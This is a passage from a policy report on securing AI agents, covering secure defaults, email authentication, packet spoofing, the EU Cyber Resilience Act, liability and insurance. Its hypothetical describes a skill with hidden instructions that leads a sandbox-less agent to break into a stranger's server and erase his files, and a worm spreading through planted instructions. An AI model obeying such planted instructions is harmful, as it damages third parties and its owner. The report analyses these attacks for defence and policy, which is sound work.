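If the unprotected share of agents falls by 20% a year (d = 20%), coverage is 49% after three years and 67% after five. In the epidemic model, stopping AgentWorm took 68% coverage with fast clean-up and 98.3% with slow clean-up. A default that applied only to new agents would take a little over five years to reach 68% and about 18 years to reach 98.3%.

A default for new agents spreads faster when the network is growing. If the network triples and nobody leaves, two thirds of its agents are new. Turnover also speeds this up, and judging by Padilla's repeated scans, it seems to be far above 20% a year among public tool servers. But the servers he rated critical disappeared less often than the rest. If that pattern holds generally, a default for new servers takes longest to reach the most dangerous ones.

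Changing existing deployments is faster but can break those that are open on purpose, such as a bucket that holds a public website. Amazon avoided that risk by leaving existing buckets unchanged, while the large mail providers accepted it and gave senders time to adapt.

### Gmail and Yahoo refuse unauthenticated bulk mail

Anyone can write a false sender on an email. To help expose forgeries, a domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) or sign each message (DKIM). With a newer technique, DMARC, the owner publishes a record asking receivers to reject mail that fails these checks, quarantine it, or take no action (the setting "p=none"). Forged mail mainly harms the people who receive it and the organisations whose names it misuses.

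Since February 2024, Google has required both new and existing senders to authenticate their email if they send 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Google enforced its requirement in stages. According to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, senders who broke the rules first got temporary errors on a small share of their messages, and gradual rejection was to follow from April 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections.

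The effect seems large, judging by Google's own figures. The company reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells email authentication, and outsiders can't check what Gmail receives. An earlier, looser rule requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail had already cut such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

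DMARC records are public, so outsiders can count them. Red Sift's *2 million organizations embrace DMARC compliance* reports that, among about 73 million domains tracked, the number with a record rose by 2.32 million between February and December 2024, more than twice the increase in the same months of 2023. Red Sift is also a vendor, but the increase fits the timing of the rules.

However, DMARC adoption was already growing before the rules. In APNIC's *The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (2024), academic researchers describe a scan of 280 million domains that showed DMARC adoption had grown by about 30% in a year. They published the scan in the proceedings of an early 2024 conference, so most or all of that growth probably came before February.

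Valimail's *DMARC growth in 2024* (2024) credits the rules with more than half a million new records among ten million leading domains by the end of February. Many were set to p=none, which means the domain owner requests no action from receivers. According to Spam Resource's *DMARC growth by numbers* (2024), a number of these adopters published records blindly, without caring about protecting their domains. Two years later, more than half of the domains with a DMARC record still had p=none, according to a scan of a million popular domains in Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*.

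Google's rules accept p=none, so these senders comply, and many have done no more than the rules require. Their own mail must still pass authentication to reach Gmail, which makes it easier to tell from forgeries. But p=none doesn't tell receivers that rely on the domain's instructions to block forged messages.

### Internet providers and forged addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a source address, which the sending computer fills in. An attacker can write a victim's address there and send small requests to many servers, whose larger replies flood the victim. The network the attacker sends from could prevent this by source-address validation, which means dropping outgoing packets that carry source addresses from outside the network. Engineers have recommended this since 2000. But Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that the network's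 operator pays for the filter while the rest of the internet benefits.

In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues measured the result with a program that tries to send packets with forged addresses from volunteers' computers to the researchers' servers. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* gives newer counts from the same project. The figures below exclude connections through address translation, a function of most home routers that often rewrites forged addresses.

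| Share that let forged packets out | May 2006 | Year to August 2019 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, wholly or partly | 20.4% | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Blocks of addresses | 18.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% |

The rows appear inconsistent because a network counts as leaky if a single block fails, so more tests of a network make finding a gap more likely. The 2006 figures come from one week of tests, while the later ones cover a year. The second row is the fairer comparison and shows little progress in twenty years, though volunteers may not be typical.

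Pressure short of compulsion had little effect. Many members of MANRS, an industry pledge on routing security, promised to filter forged packets, but in tests through address translation 25% of members' networks let them out, compared with 22% of all networks. *Martians Among Us* (Anghel, Lone and colleagues, 2025) notes that the pledge only recommends filtering for network operators. Luckie and colleagues also sent 1,877 private warnings and saw no measurable effect. When they began naming leaky networks on public mailing lists, fixes rose from about 11 a month to 21. But they had no comparison group, and Brazil, where many of the fixes occurred, was also training its operators. By August 2019 they had seen repairs in 352 address blocks and no sign of repair in 4,480.

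Self-interest does not fully explain why operators leave out filters, because many also neglect one that protects their own machines. This filter blocks packets that arrive from outside with a forged inside address. In tests, 67% of networks failed to apply it fully, more than twice the share that let forged packets out. Luckie and colleagues point to a lack of time and knowledge. Even the temporary wireless networks at internet engineers' meetings often lacked outgoing filters until somebody complained, and the problem recurred at later meetings. The researchers conclude that only equipment makers could reach the remaining networks, by switching the filter on by default.

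### What separated the successes from the failure

| Case | Were existing deployments changed? | Could a few firms refuse? | Did the party that paid benefit? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Only on upgrade, and only without a saved address | No | Yes | Open servers fell by about 90% in a decade, for several reasons |
| Amazon S3 | No | Yes, Amazon runs every bucket | Yes | No independent count |
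| Bulk mail | Yes | Yes, Google and Yahoo | Yes, once refusal was the alternative | Google reports 65% fewer unauthenticated messages |
| Forged addresses | Left to each provider | In part, but few did | No | Little change in twenty years |

Before Gmail began refusing unauthenticated mail, senders who skipped authentication saved effort and left other people to deal with the forgeries. After the change, they risked their own mail not arriving. Few bulk senders could ignore that risk, because Google and Microsoft together receive the mail of more than 38% of the million domains in Berezin's scan.

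A provider that can refuse harmful traffic does not always do so. Some networks reach the internet through a single larger provider, which could filter their forged packets without disturbing legitimate traffic. Luckie and colleagues tested 438 such networks and found that 21.5% still let forged packets out, compared with 25.2% of all tested networks. The larger providers hesitated, partly because a customer might later add a second connection that the filter would disrupt. Gmail had more reason to act because its own users received the forged mail.

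Gmail could check each message as it arrived, but nobody can tell from outside whether a network filters forged packets, so the researchers needed volunteers inside the networks.

### Which of these conditions hold for agents

Agent software is more like MongoDB than S3, because most owners run their own copy and decide when to upgrade. OpenClaw's start-up check therefore doesn't protect a gateway whose owner stays on an old version. A hosting company or chat platform could require protections for both old and new agents.

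Cloud and hosting firms could act as gatekeepers for exposed gateways. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 17,470 instances on the internet, 98.6% of them with such firms. A host could find the open ones and block them, but its incentives are closer to those of the larger internet providers than to Gmail's, because the owner of the exposed agent is its paying customer and many of the people that agent could harm are not.

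No service can impose protections across agent messaging the way Gmail could for email. WhatsApp could refuse an agent's account and ClawHub can refuse a skill, but MCP lets any agent contact any server that will accept it. A receiver can check a token, as Gmail checks a signature, but it can't see whether the agent runs in a sandbox, just as outsiders can't see whether a provider filters its traffic.

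Whether the owner benefits depends on the defence. A gateway login protects Marta's own files, so a good default may be enough for most owners, as it may have been for MongoDB. A limit on outgoing messages mostly protects other people, as source-address validation does. The record of internet providers suggests that recommendations and pledges would not persuade many owners to adopt such a limit. The importing firm could require one for access to its invoice server, but it would need some proof that Marta had kept the limit on.

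A threshold like Gmail's 5,000 messages a day could also be useful in agent networks. It exempts small senders and covers those who reach the most people. Similarly, protecting the busiest agents first stopped the worm at lower coverage in the epidemic model. A chat platform could set such a threshold because it can count each account's messages. Marta's agent, with one group and six clients, would probably fall below it.

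## Laws, official guidance and liability

A legislature can impose a defence even on people who have nothing to lose by being refused access to a service, whereas Gmail and Yahoo could demand authentication only from senders who wanted to reach their users. The broadest law of this kind is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which applies to nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Annex I, Part I, point 2(b) requires manufacturers to supply their products with a "secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product.

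### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires, and when

That duty doesn't apply yet. Most of the Act's obligations take effect on 11 December 2027, but its reporting obligations began on 11 September 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Under Article 14, a manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. At the end of 2026, a company will therefore still be able to sell an agent with its sandbox off without breaching the Act's rule on defaults, but it will have to report such attacks.

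Products sold before December 2027 have to meet the security requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards (Article 69). A security patch normally doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a new feature does if it changes what the product is for or raises the risk in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee. Developers often add features to agent software, so many older products would probably come under the new rules fairly soon.

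Annex I also requires protection against unauthorised access, for example through authentication (point 2(d)). Point 2(i) comes closest to addressing the harm an unprotected agent does to others. It requires manufacturers to minimise a product's negative effect on the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. That covers an agent that floods a stranger's server with traffic, but it doesn't clearly cover one that forwards a poisoned invoice, which steals the recipient's files without interrupting its service.

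The Act doesn't mention sandboxes. Each manufacturer applies the requirements based on its own assessment of its product's risks, so a company that ships an agent with the sandbox off would have to justify that choice in its assessment. National authorities can disagree and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 64). Because the duty falls on the manufacturer, the Act can at most ensure that a defence is on by default, and Marta could still switch the sandbox off.

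### Frameworks, skills and tool servers

Whether agent software falls under the Act depends mainly on whether somebody supplies it commercially. Signs of commercial supply include charging a price, selling technical support for more than it costs, using the software to earn money from other services, and accepting donations that exceed costs. The Act doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers don't monetise, even if companies helped pay for its development.

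An organisation that gives open-source software sustained support may be an "open-source software steward" if the software is meant for commercial use. Under Article 24 of the Cyber Resilience Act, stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Commission didn't say whether organisations that provide only incidental support are exempt.

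| Software | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| An agent framework that its makers publish free and don't monetise | Outside |
| The same framework, with a foundation supporting it for commercial use | Light duties for the foundation |
| A paid agent that a company builds on the framework | Covered, including the free components |
| A hobbyist's free skill | Outside |
| A skill that earns its publisher referral fees | Probably covered |
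| A marketplace that only hosts other people's skills | Outside, as far as the hosting goes |
| Tool-server software that a company sells for others to install | Covered |
| The importing firm's own hosted tool server | Outside, unless the firm also supplies a product that needs it |

The last row follows from the Act's definition of remote data processing. A hosted service belongs to a product if the product's manufacturer developed it, or had it developed, and the product would lose one of its functions without it. If the importing firm sold an ordering app that relied on its invoice server, the server would have to meet the Act's requirements along with the app. Marta's agent works without the server and comes from a different manufacturer, so an invoice server with no login would probably not break the Act. A separate directive, NIS2, generally covers only medium-sized and larger cloud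 providers.

The Act can still affect free frameworks through the companies that build on them. Those companies must check the components they use, for example by reviewing their security update history or running tests. If they find a vulnerability in an open-source component, they have to fix it and tell its maintainers. Steptoe's *CRA Countdown* points out that the Act applies to any company selling in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act makes some allowance for alpha and beta versions, which developers may release for testing, but only for as long as the testing takes.

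The Commission published guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, although cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent site, expects the supervising authorities to use it as their reference point. No court has yet decided how the Act applies to an agent framework, so the table could be wrong in places.

### Password rules in Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom has had a much narrower mandate since 29 April 2024. Regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 require a consumer device that can connect to the internet or a network to have a password that is unique to the device or set by the user. A preset password must not come from a simple sequence or from public information. An inspector can easily test this by buying two devices and comparing their passwords. The rule doesn't stop a user from choosing a weak password.

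The British rule covers physical products and exempts ordinary laptops and desktops, so it would apply to a smart speaker sold with an agent inside but not to an agent that Marta downloads to her laptop. The fallback token in E2B's example code was the kind of shared password that the rule forbids, but the rule doesn't cover that software.

Since 2020, a similar law in California has required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. For devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, a unique preset password or a forced password change at first use can satisfy that duty. This law, too, applies to physical devices.

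No US federal statute sets security requirements for agent software in general. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose practices cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. People harmed by somebody else's agent often couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm, because they can't change that agent's settings. But the commission has to bring cases one at a time, usually after the harm has happened.

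The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards American companies widely follow, asked for information on AI agent security. Anthropic and others responded in March 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum cites Anthropic's response. NIST has also started an initiative on agent standards. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory.

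### Guidance that binds nobody

The most demanding advice comes jointly from the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain cases and refer them to a person. Every call between agents, or from an agent to a service, should use mutual TLS, in which both ends prove their identity with certificates. Each organisation should also keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse access to all others.

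The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. If the proof also covered the sandbox, the importing firm could check whether Marta's agent runs inside an approved one, which it can't do today. The firm still couldn't tell from the proof whether somebody had hijacked the agent. AgentWorm put its instructions into the files an agent reads and didn't change the program, so an infected agent could still pass a check of its code.

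The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) advises owners of agent systems to map an agent's workflow, find the points where an attacker could get in, and then choose controls for each stage of development. Its examples include coding assistants and automated client onboarding. This method can reveal a missing login, but owners choose the controls themselves and have little reason to pay for one that mostly protects other people.

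Reid and colleagues deal most directly with harm that crosses organisational boundaries. They identify failures that no single organisation's controls can address, and gaps that voluntary coalitions aren't in a position to close. They include standards for agent identity in the missing infrastructure. Their report doesn't cover direct dealings between two consumers' agents or make policy recommendations, and the Australian government hasn't committed to any action because of it.

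The Frontier Model Forum warns that the security of controls in open standards such as MCP depends on how carefully people implement them. It also notes that current login standards fit agents badly because they assume predictable software acting for a single authenticated party. One measure it discusses is to forbid an agent from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders, all of which Marta's agent has.

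She could comply by cutting off the agent's access to her documents, but that would do little to protect her clients. Removing its ability to send messages would protect them much better, but the agent could no longer answer them.

There is no penalty for ignoring any of this advice, but it could still have legal weight, because a judge deciding whether an operator was careless may look at what the security agencies recommended.

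### A stranger's server

Suppose Marta, who lives in an EU country, installs another receipt skill from ClawHub. The skill contains hidden instructions, and her agent, with its sandbox off, breaks into a home server belonging to Jonas, a carpenter she has never met. The agent erases his family photographs and his firm's order files. Jonas has no contract with anyone involved, and compensation rules differ between countries.

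His first possible defendant is Marta. He would generally have to prove that she was careless and that this caused his loss. OpenClaw's guidance was to treat skills as trusted code, which helps Jonas. The GitHub survey that found no sandbox switched on helps Marta, because it suggests that she did what other owners do. But following common practice isn't always a good defence. In the American case of the *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a court held the owners of two tugs responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tug companies supplied them.

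Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Marta could not use that defence there, but she could still argue that she was not careless or that the harm was not foreseeable.

A claim against the framework's developer could rest on the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853). According to the recitals to the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products whether or not they were at fault. It expressly includes software (Article 4) and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2), so Jonas could probably not use it against volunteers who publish a framework for free. If Marta had bought her agent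 from a company that built it on the same framework, he could sue the company.

Jonas would then have to show that the agent was defective. A court would ask what safety the public is entitled to expect, taking account of cybersecurity requirements. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on defaults applies, a breach by the company could lead the court to presume a defect (Article 10). The company couldn't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal wrote the skill (Article 13). Its defence would be stronger if it had released an update that would have prevented the attack and Marta hadn't installed it.

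Even if Jonas won, he could claim the cost of restoring the photographs but not the order files, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes (Article 6). Companies can't claim under the directive, so if Marta's agent damaged the importing firm's invoices, the firm would have to rely on its contracts and on national law.

The skill's author is the most blameworthy defendant and perhaps the hardest to find. Researchers have traced malicious skills to particular ClawHub accounts, but Jonas can't tell from an account name whom to sue. The law is less clear if the author was honest and merely wrote a skill that an attacker could exploit. A skill can consist largely of written instructions, and the Product Liability Directive covers software but not mere information. It is unclear whether a court would treat text that a language model carries out as software or information.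 The directive wouldn't apply at all if the author gave the skill away as a hobby.

ClawHub could rely on the EU's Digital Services Act. Under Article 6, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material that users upload, as long as it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. Scanning uploads doesn't by itself forfeit this protection. The protection might not cover the skill that a security firm exposed in March 2026, because people could still download it in mid-May. But Jonas would need evidence that ClawHub knew about the skill, such as a report someone had sent it, and a public blog post might not be enough.

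Jonas's most practical claim is therefore probably against Marta, who may not have the money to pay him.

### Proving where an infection came from

In the example, Jonas knows that the attack came from Marta's agent, but a victim often would not know the source. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity leaves logs that look legitimate. When several agents contribute to one outcome, fragmented records make it hard to tell which of them caused it. Repeating the events may not help, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt.

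A worm can also be hard to trace. AgentWorm's instructions changed as each agent reworded them for the next, so an investigator couldn't always match the text on one machine with the text on another. If Marta caught the worm from one of her six clients and there was no evidence of which one, the probability for each would be about 17%. English and American civil courts usually require proof that something is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50%.

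Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot hit his eye. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could show that his shot hadn't caused the injury. Marta could try the same argument, but she would have to prove that every client she sued had been careless.

A different problem arises when a worm infects nearly every agent, as it does in the epidemic model when clean-up is slow and there are no defences. Even if Marta's agent had been safe, any one victim would almost certainly have caught the worm from another agent, so she can argue that her carelessness made no difference. Every other owner can make the same argument, even though together they caused the whole outbreak.

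Better records would help, and the agencies recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, kept where the agents can't write to it, so that a hijacked agent can't erase its traces. Mutual TLS on its own doesn't stop a sender from later denying that it sent a message, although the agencies claim that it ensures this property, called non-repudiation. Both ends of a connection hold the same session keys, so either could have made up the record that it shows a court. A digital signature on each message would be stronger evidence, and the agencies recommend signatures for commands. A signature would still show only that Marta's agent sent the message, not who told the agent to send it.

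The Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove claims against manufacturers. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. These rules help a victim who already knows which product was involved, but they don't help anyone find out whose agent started an infection.

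### How liability changes the operator's choice

The earlier example with two operators gives an idea of how often claims have to succeed. Protection cost Marta 25. If her client was unprotected, it reduced her own expected loss by 10 and her client's by 40. Suppose that she has to compensate her client for a share s of the losses that her agent passes on, because the other claims fail or nobody makes them. Protection is then worth buying if

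10 + 40s > 25,

which means that s has to exceed 37.5%. If the client is already protected, the condition is 20 + 50s > 25, and 10% is enough. Liability can therefore work even when many claims fail, though the share needed rises with the cost of protection.

The calculation assumes that Marta can pay. If she has savings of €20,000 and her agent could cause €2 million in damage, the threat of being sued for more than €20,000 gives her no further reason to be careful.

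Insurance can deal with that problem. An insurer that covers the harm Marta's agent does to others would pay the victims, and it could offer her a lower premium for switching on the sandbox. The contract could also let the insurer inspect her settings, which her clients can rarely do. Carelessness would then raise her premium every year, whether or not anything went wrong.

However, insurance can't make up for claims that fail. If s is 20%, an insurer expects protection to save it only 8 of the 40, so it won't offer a discount of more than 8. With the 10 that Marta saves herself, she gets back at most 18, which is less than 25. An insurer may also charge careful and careless owners the same premium if checking their settings costs more than it saves.

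Insurers rely on applicants to describe their security truthfully. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the firm had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the firm agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover gives owners a reason to keep their defences on, but cancelling a policy because the owner lied can leave victims without compensation.

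Damage from worms is also hard to insure. A car insurer can predict its yearly costs fairly well because most accidents are independent, whereas a single worm could produce thousands of claims in one week. Insurers might cap their payments or exclude such events. Governments could make insurance compulsory for agents with wide access, as they do for cars. EU countries have funds that compensate the victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers, and a similar fund could pay people harmed by an agent that nobody can trace.

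### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the classic comparison of liability with safety rules. Liability has the advantage when the people who run an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does, and it takes less administrative work because courts act only when harm occurs. Rules are better suited to cases where those responsible couldn't pay for the damage or would probably never be sued.

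An open gateway meets both of Shavell's conditions for rules. Many owners have modest means and victims may never learn how an attacker reached them, while regulators know as well as anyone that a gateway on the internet needs a password. A rule also works before anyone is hurt. It would have helped the people whose details were in the exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, because someone whose phone number leaks has too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

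Rules written in advance work poorly when harm depends on context, such as who may see which invoice, or when attacks change faster than a legislature can amend them. A court can judge afterwards whether Marta took reasonable care given the information she had. Liability also gives her a reason to add defences that no rule requires, while an operator who only has to follow the rules may do no more than that.

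Liability is weakest against small losses spread over many people and against worms whose path nobody can reconstruct. It can also deter volunteers who fear claims they could never pay, which is one argument for exempting free software. The drawback is that neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the Product Liability Directive gives the victim much protection when the software is free, its author earns nothing from it, and the operator is a private person with no insurance.

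A breach of the Act's rule on defaults may help an injured person prove a defect under the directive, so manufacturers could face compensation claims as well as a fine. Some companies would like compliance to protect them from such claims. That would make their costs easier to predict, but it would also remove their reason to fix dangers the rules had missed. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from following a legal requirement (Article 11), but meeting the minimum requirements is not in itself a defence.
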